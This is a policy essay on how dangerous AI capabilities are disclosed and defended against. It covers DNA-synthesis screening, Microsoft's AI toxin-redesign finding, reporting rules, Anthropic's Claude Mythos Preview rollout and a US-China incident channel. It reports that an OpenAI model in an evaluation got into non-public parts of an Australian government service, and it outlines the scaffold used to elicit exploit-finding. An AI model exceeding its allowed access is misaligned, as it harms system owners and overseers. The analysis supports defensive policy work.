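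How much this early access helps depends on the slower steps of writing and installing patches. Suppose the software a hospital uses has 1,000 flaws, and defenders have a model that can find such flaws six months before anybody else has anything similar. They find 90% of the flaws, the vendors patch 80% of those, and the hospital installs 75% of the patches. That closes 54% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75) and leaves 460 open. A model that found every flaw would still leave 400 open. With the original model, installing 95% of the patches would leave 316 open.

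These percentages are invented, but they show why having more people to install patches may help more than having a better model. They also make the scenario's happy ending look optimistic, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw. Defenders would presumably patch the worst flaws first, and a hospital can disconnect equipment that it can't patch. But new software brings new flaws, and the next model may find some that this one missed, so the work has to start again with each generation.

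Developers can help by giving defenders access to a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital argues that companies should time releases according to how much defenders can absorb, and should publish the rules for early access, including who is eligible. Early access works much like the advance notice that vendors give security companies. But while a vendor can't take back a leaked exploit, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it.

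The resulting patches also protect a rival's hospitals if they run the same software, and the vendor's notice doesn't have to mention the model.

### When there is nothing to patch

If a model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen, its developer can try to keep that help away from novices. *Coordinated Pausing* goes further and proposes that all leading developers stop certain research and development when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. These measures work only while few companies can build such models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting models becomes less feasible as smaller groups learn to train them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

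It divides the remaining measures by when they act. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder even though people have the capability. After somebody has misused it, defence limits the first harm and remedy limits the harm that follows. For an engineered disease, avoidance could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, defence could mean detecting an outbreak early, and remedy could mean having treatments and hospital beds ready. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a biosecurity plan that similarly runs from prevention and detection to response and resilience. It adds attribution, since an attacker who expects to be identified may be deterred.

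Screening DNA orders is probably the closest of these to a patch. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Before making it, they can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or the related molecule RNA, so screening can hinder many different plans.

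It has taken a very long time to introduce. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace what happened next:

- In June 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed screening all orders.
- In 2006 a journalist from the *Guardian* ordered a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London.
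- In 2009 two groups of suppliers adopted separate screening codes.
- In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance, which it didn't finish revising until 2023.
- In 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. A new executive order countermanded this in 2025.

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as much stronger than the 2024 version. Suppliers must use screening software that the government has tested, check who their customers are and report suspicious orders. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. But the policy covers only buyers with federal research money, and it won't be fully in force until October 2027. Even then, more than 23 years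 after Church's proposal, a privately funded American laboratory will be able to buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, unless Congress passes one of the bills before it. The heads of the major AI companies were among those who urged Congress to act in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic nucleic acid orders go unscreened. IFP thinks roughly 80% of suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. ARI's estimate doesn't show that suppliers have reached that level, because it counts orders, and a few large suppliers may handle most of them. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider adoption.

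IFP's figure also assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers skip the checks. If 80% of suppliers screen, a buyer who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being checked, but a buyer with a list of the others can avoid checks entirely. Publishing that list might shame the remaining suppliers into screening, as Project Zero's deadlines push vendors to fix bugs, but until they did, it would mainly help buyers who want to avoid being checked.

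Screening is also harder to spread across borders than a patch. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep American customers. A Chinese supplier with only Chinese customers would not have that reason to comply, and a dangerous virus made with its DNA could still spread to the United States.

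### A biological finding that did have a patch

In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, set out to test in a computer simulation whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software wouldn't recognise it. Most of the redesigned versions could have passed the screening. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* calls this the first biological "zero day", though it acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect.

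The researchers handled the finding much as a vendor and a coordinator would. They consulted Microsoft's cybersecurity staff, told the leaders of two DNA suppliers about it, and brought in companies that make screening software. To decide whom it was safe to tell, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included.

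Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that researchers worked confidentially for ten months, then sent a patch to DNA suppliers around the world. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Its abstract reports that the patches greatly improved detection.

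This is the best evidence that CVD can work for biology, and it worked across borders. But the group patched the screening software, which its makers could change. The AI tools that redesigned the toxin were open source and stayed available. The patch made no difference at suppliers that don't screen, and Microsoft expects more weaknesses to appear. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly warns that comparing orders with lists of known dangers will probably miss some future designs.

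The group also had to assemble its own network. According to War on the Rocks, cybersecurity has fairly developed structures for sharing information, but government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks. A tester who discovers a dangerous biological capability may have no obvious equivalent of CERT/CC to call.

### An embargo that no fix will end

The embargo on the surname bug ends when the patch is ready, or at the deadline if the company is late. There will be no patch for a model that can help with biological weapons. A 90-day deadline wouldn't help much either, because the hospitals and health agencies that have to prepare didn't cause the problem and can't finish preparing in 90 days.

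An embargo on a capability finding therefore only gives defenders a head start. It ends when a competitor builds a similar model, someone steals the original or the finding leaks, whether or not the defenders are ready. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that how well society's measures work depends on how much time passes between developers telling governments about a capability and malicious or irresponsible actors getting it.

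Suppose this takes six months. PHP's maintainers could have prepared their fix in that time with more than three months to spare. The new American policy on DNA screening will take about eleven months to come fully into force, even though its requirements are already settled. Six months' warning could speed up work already under way, but it would be too late to start from nothing. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants developers to report precursors, the weaker abilities that tend to come before a dangerous one, as soon as they find them. That would give slow defences more time but also cause more false alarms.

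Secrecy can also delay the measures that the head start is for. A health agency can't easily ask for money to prepare for a danger it isn't allowed to mention, and legislators want evidence. Representative Ted Lieu told *Politico* in 2024 that fear of advanced models wasn't enough of a basis for legislation, and that he would need to know what threat a law was meant to stop.

A developer could reasonably set separate embargoes on the finding that its model has a dangerous capability and on the method used to elicit it. It could announce fairly early that the model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, since agencies and DNA suppliers can act on that without knowing the method. The announcement might encourage other laboratories to look for the same capability, which is a bigger worry when they belong to a rival state. Hospitals have little use for the elicitation method,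 so the developer could keep it secret for as long as secrecy makes misuse harder. Secrecy stops helping once anyone can download a model that gives the same help in response to a plain question, so the developer would need to check for this whenever somebody releases a strong open-weight model.

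## Who is told about dangerous capabilities today, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic publicly announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Only about 50 organisations could use the model, and maintainers of the affected software received private reports of individual bugs. Anthropic made most of these choices itself, because few rules require a developer to tell anyone what its models can do.

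### The reporting routes

President Biden introduced such a rule in 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies that trained the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to Mondaq (2026).

After Mythos, the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme through an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to come under the order. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that a draft allowed 90 days, but the White House worried about losing ground to China.

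The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the NSA would see a model like Mythos Preview before Microsoft or the Linux Foundation did. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes the arrangement as vetting before public release, which is a later point.

California and New York have their own laws on the most advanced models, though a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about ways around safeguards under an agreement that also lets them share "capabilities of concern".

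| Route | Who hears | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | NSA and other federal agencies | A developer volunteers a model that may be strong at hacking | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | An assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company | Normally every three months |
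| California's SB 53 | The public | Release of a new model | On release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Training passes a computing threshold | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office | Release of a model in the EU | On release, with a short extension in some cases |
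| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other member companies | A member decides to share | None |

Suppose again that testers ask an unreleased model to break into a copy of the clinic's network, and it succeeds. California's deadline for reporting incidents would not start, because nobody was harmed and the model did what the testers asked. The state would learn of the finding only if the developer included it in its quarterly summary. California's duties also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so models that hack well but took less computing to train are not covered.

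The EU route has a similar gap. The AI Office gets a detailed report on a model's dangers when the model goes on sale in Europe, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before that report is due.

China requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, but the assessment mostly concerns what the chatbot will say. No published Chinese rule appears to require a developer to report that its model can hack or help with weapons. The 2021 rule applies if the model finds flaws in the developer's own products, but the industry ministry could receive many such bug reports without learning about the model that found the flaws.

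Developers have thought for some time about telling each other about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process, modelled on CVD, for developers to share significant risks and mitigations. The Forum's agreement creates roughly such a process, but the best-documented recent use of the Forum has been against Chinese competitors. The Next Web reports that by early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share intelligence about distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.

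Only the American order offers a government access to a model before any outside partner gets it. None of these routes sends a finding to a rival government. California's requirement that companies publish a summary of the risks comes closest, since officials in Beijing can read it on a company's website. The EU's rules could also give European regulators information about Chinese models, because a Chinese developer that sells a large enough model in Europe must send the AI Office the same notifications as an American one.

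### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the capability in general terms and named the first organisations that would use the model for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It didn't plan to release the model generally, and had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

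*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of the model's ability to exploit software flaws. In one test, models tried to build exploits from flaws in the Firefox web browser. Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

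The team also published its elicitation method. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain interesting bugs, and the team started separate copies on the most promising files to spread out the search. Another copy checked the resulting reports and threw out trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a connection, along with several dozen other findings.

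An elicitation method can be the most dangerous part of a capability finding, but the one used with Mythos Preview was so simple that any competent team could have guessed it. It was also of little use without a model as good as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic protected the model rather than the method.

A competing laboratory could learn more from Carlini and colleagues' statement that Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A Chinese developer could take that as encouragement, since it was already trying to improve its models' coding, and as a warning to test its next model for the same ability.

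Anthropic withheld most details of the individual bugs in April because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. It published hashes of some of the withheld details. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. People can't practically work out the document from its hash, but if Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Anthropic published the hash of a document describing a flaw in an unnamed program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart. This proved that Anthropic had written something down by that date, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaw was real until they saw the document.

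The model, the finding about it and the bugs therefore went to different people:

| | Who got it | What China got |
|---|---|---|
| The capability finding | Everyone, on 7 April | The same documents as everyone else |
| The model | About 50 organisations at first, all approved by Anthropic | No access |
| The individual bugs | Maintainers first, then the public, within 135 days of the report under the policy at the time | Patches for any affected software that it uses |

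Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model directly, but not every public authority had that access. Three weeks after the announcement, California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) warned public bodies about the model in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). The bulletin links to the state's form for reporting AI safety incidents, but the sources it lists are Anthropic's publication, security companies and Reuters. It also mentions that three people had gained access to Mythos without permission through another company's systems. Anthropic cut off their access and reported no other problems of this kind.

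### Many bugs found, few patched

At first, Glasswing's members had to keep their findings inside the programme, which was awkward for a company that found a flaw in someone else's component. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the terms to let members decide whether to share findings and tools with outsiders, provided they followed the usual disclosure practice. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists government agencies, maintainers and journalists among the outsiders members may now tell. Members of Congress had worried that the secrecy would hold back other defenders.

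*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic was separately scanning over 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported an estimated 530 high or critical bugs to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

Anthropic gave three explanations: most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can only include bugs that had already been patched.

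Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work. On 2 November it showed:

- 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models
- 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, of which they confirmed 6,009 as real
- 5,087 reported to maintainers of 680 projects
- 629 patched, about 12% of those reported

These figures cover bugs of every severity, so they can't show whether patching got better or worse after May. The share of real bugs patched is probably somewhat higher than 12%, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be mistaken. Anthropic also found in November that it had been counting many duplicates of its own findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Still, the 90-day window accounts for less of the low patch rate than it did in May.

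The security firms had confirmed 6,009 bugs but had sent out only 1,862 reports. Some of the remaining bugs were duplicates or already known to maintainers, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and unreported because it lacks the capacity to process them. Anthropic may therefore hold thousands of confirmed zero-days. It intends to report them, unlike an intelligence agency that keeps flaws to use, but anyone who stole the list could exploit them.

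Anthropic also had trouble keeping to its own timetable. In June the security company VulnCheck found ten bugs that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Anthropic has since published many more entries. For bugs that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for high and critical bugs and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days, which would have been too long even with the extension, although Anthropic can make exceptions for unusually complicated fixes. The shorter target makes sense if other people's models will find the same bugs within weeks, but it will be hard on volunteers who already can't keep up.

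Companies that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI is trying to give open-source projects some of the same help through Patch the Planet.

### Washington's limits on access

Anthropic wanted to add more members, and the White House initially objected. In late April it opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement to Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). (The officials presumably worried about the government's own access.)

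On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of countries friendly to the United States, including Japan, India, Germany and South Korea. The Next Web reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined.

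Ten days later the US government intervened much more forcefully, with export controls that shut down Anthropic's public model Fable 5 and also covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish it.

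Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, so American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 because of an order aimed at foreigners. The company's other models stayed available, presumably including the older Mythos Preview. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were on the list of partners.

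In its June order on testing, the government had promised not to create a licensing system, but it could still use export law to stop a release within days. A developer that volunteers a finding therefore has to consider that officials might use the finding to shut the model down.

### The Chinese request

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted a closed-door meeting in Singapore after the Mythos announcement. It was a Track 2 dialogue, in which people without official authority discuss matters their governments might take up later. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, adds that the exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council.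 US officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but this is an inference, and the representative could have asked on their own initiative.

The refusal is understandable. Under the 2021 rule, a Chinese software company that used Mythos to check its own products would have had to report each flaw to the industry ministry. Access would also have made distillation easier, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web. The model could also write exploits, in addition to finding bugs.

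In August, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times, 2026) reported continuing concern among Chinese officials about what American models could do in cyberattacks. The two presidents were due to meet on 24 September. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) contrasts this private fear of one closed model with China's public support for open AI.

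Zhou Hongyi, who heads the security company 360, complained to the *Wall Street Journal* that a tool this important to attack and defence "can't remain solely in American hands". In 2017 the head of the same company had argued that vulnerabilities found by Chinese researchers should stay in China, so 360 had not always supported sharing.

### How quickly others caught up

In April, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations expected rivals to copy the model's abilities within months. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, he cited reports that OpenAI, which wasn't in Glasswing, was about six months behind. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

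OpenAI got close sooner than that, at least by some measures. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to several cyber benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

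A newer version of Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 in a different AISI test, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The test uses simulated attacks in which a model has to get through a whole network step by step. In May, the newer version completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These success rates are rough because there were only ten attempts at each simulation.

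On 13 June, 67 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. News outlets soon ran headlines saying it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Much of this coverage was based on a test by the security company Semgrep, which Sivesind (2026) describes in *Alert*. The test covered one type of flaw, in which a website shows a private record to anyone who changes a number in the address. For example, a patient might change 1041 to 1042 in the link to their appointment and see someone else's.

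GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, scored 32% to 37%. The score combines the share of real flaws that a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so a tool that found 39% of the flaws and was right in 39% of its reports would score 39%. Both tools did fairly badly, and Semgrep didn't compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos. Z.ai also claimed wider parity, but outsiders had little chance to check while Mythos was hard to get.

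The test also didn't cover building exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the pieces of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. A model can be good at noticing that an appointment number is unprotected without being able to do this.

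Even so, GLM-5.2 changed what a restriction could achieve. The US government showed in June that it could have Mythos 5 switched off, but nobody can do that to a copy of GLM-5.2 running on someone's own computer. The Chinese models Kimi K2.7 and Kimi K3 could also find vulnerabilities.

### Whether the restriction bought time

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. Glasswing clearly did this for some defenders. Firefox's users got fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that attackers might otherwise have had the chance to exploit first, and the maintainers of OpenBSD and the Linux kernel patched serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

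But the window was short, and most open-source projects couldn't make much use of it. Three weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported. Some criminals also hadn't needed to wait for a Mythos-class model to leak or be released. According to The Next Web, Google's threat researchers confirmed in May the first known case of criminals using an AI model to find a zero-day and build an exploit, which they then used.

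Sivesind quotes Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio, who argues that restrictions deny American defenders the best tools while their adversaries can still use GLM-5.2. This is a good argument against the June shutdown, which took a tool away from security firms and hospitals' suppliers, but a weaker one against Glasswing, which gave defenders the better model first. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it the same day, when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the bugs. The length of the head start also depended on OpenAI and Z.ai, neither of which had made any commitment to Anthropic.

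The Chinese complaint also has some force. Chinese clinics benefit when somebody patches Linux or Firefox, but Glasswing's members had no reason to scan booking software that only Chinese clinics use. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in US government systems. According to a report relayed by The Next Web, Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt the model, and sources said the agency could use it to attack networks in countries including China and Iran. Beijing can't verify this from outside, but would be foolish to assume the report is false. Anthropic's own announcement argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI, which gave Beijing little reason to expect the company to be neutral.

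China could respond by building its own tools, and GLM-5.2 already let Chinese companies search their own code for some kinds of flaw. Partial access may also be possible. Since August, Anthropic has offered products in which Mythos 5 runs in the background and customers receive only a result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot ask the model for an exploit. A Chinese hospital supplier could in principle use such a service. But it would have to let an American company's model read its source code, and the scan would produce a list of unpatched flaws in Chinese hospitals' software, so the refusal might well come from Beijing.

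## What one rival state could tell another about a dangerous capability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly, so no government had to decide what to tell a rival in private. A government may face that choice with the next finding. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that could carry a private warning, although they intended it for a different kind of message.

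### The channel agreed in September 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that US and Chinese economic officials met in New York before the visit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings of potential threats.

The two governments then announced the outcome in different terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". SI is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference probably doesn't mean much. But it could cause an argument if an incident involved a fairly ordinary model and one side decided that the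 channel didn't cover it because the model wasn't super-intelligent.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Separately, the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

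On 28 September, a reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that the arrangement looked closer to the American position than the Chinese one. China had favoured broad international rules, while the United States wanted an arrangement limited to safety and early warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum but was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

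The most detailed agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its October article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told Yuyuan Tantian that time was short in September, so the specifics would have to wait until November.

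In New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his account, either government could also quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had announced a date for the dialogue, who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

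Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions one. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

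The leaders discussed AI in November, but none of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any decision on thresholds, staffing or follow-up. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An incident and a capability are different news

In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might reasonably have taken it for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this kind of mistake could happen because the United States and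 China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a call or how to respond to one.

An incident notice would help if an American test went wrong and the model got into a Chinese ministry's computers. An American official could call to explain what had happened, when the test started and stopped, and which computers the model had touched. The Chinese could check this against their own records. The call would have to come within hours, before anyone retaliated, and it would reveal little that the ministry's technicians couldn't find out themselves.

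A capability notice would warn of something that hasn't happened yet. When testers find that an unreleased model can break into a copy of a clinic's network, technicians abroad see nothing unusual. The recipient has months to use the warning but can't check it against its own records. It also learns about a capability it might not have discovered for a long time.

The September agreement seems to leave out capability findings. The channel covers incidents, and the exchange of best practices that Bessent described covers how to test models, which is much less sensitive than what the tests found. The early warnings of "potential threats" that officials discussed in New York might have included capabilities, but that phrase appears in neither government's announcement. Some cases would involve both an incident and a capability finding. If somebody stole a model that can attack hospitals, the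 theft would be an incident, but the warning would be useless unless the caller also explained what the model could do.

### What states report about radiation and disease

Rival states have already promised to warn each other about two other dangers that cross borders.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The contamination had come from Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident on the evening of the 28th. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

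The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The state can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report those voluntarily.

Compliance with the duty to notify other states of nuclear accidents has been mixed. In March 2011, Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day it began. The next month, South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without warning it first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no other country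 has accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the duty to notify never applied.

The World Health Organization's rules are stricter on paper. After Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations. A state must now assess whether an unusual health event has a serious impact, is unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox.

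On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for confirmation the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, although WHO's rules require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Chinese scientists had already worked out the virus's genome, but none published it until 11 January.

In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, as international health rules intended. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that it was being punished for being good at detecting variants. A country that is first to find and report a dangerous AI capability might similarly face pressure to hand over the model or switch it off.

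Neither treaty penalizes a state for failing to notify, but somebody else is likely to find out, because radiation drifts and sick people travel. WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the state to explain. No equivalent of the alarm at Forsmark would reveal an AI capability until the developer releases the model or somebody uses it, so a government could keep quiet about one for months with little risk of being caught.

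### The parts of a notice

Any such notice needs seven parts. The two treaties specify nearly all of them, but very few are covered in the public statements about the US-China channel.

| | Nuclear accident convention | WHO rules | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release that may matter to another state | Two of four criteria, or a listed disease | A "serious incident", undefined |
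| Sender | State responsible for the facility | National contact office | Government of the country whose model is involved |
| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | WHO, which informs other states | The other government, office unnamed |
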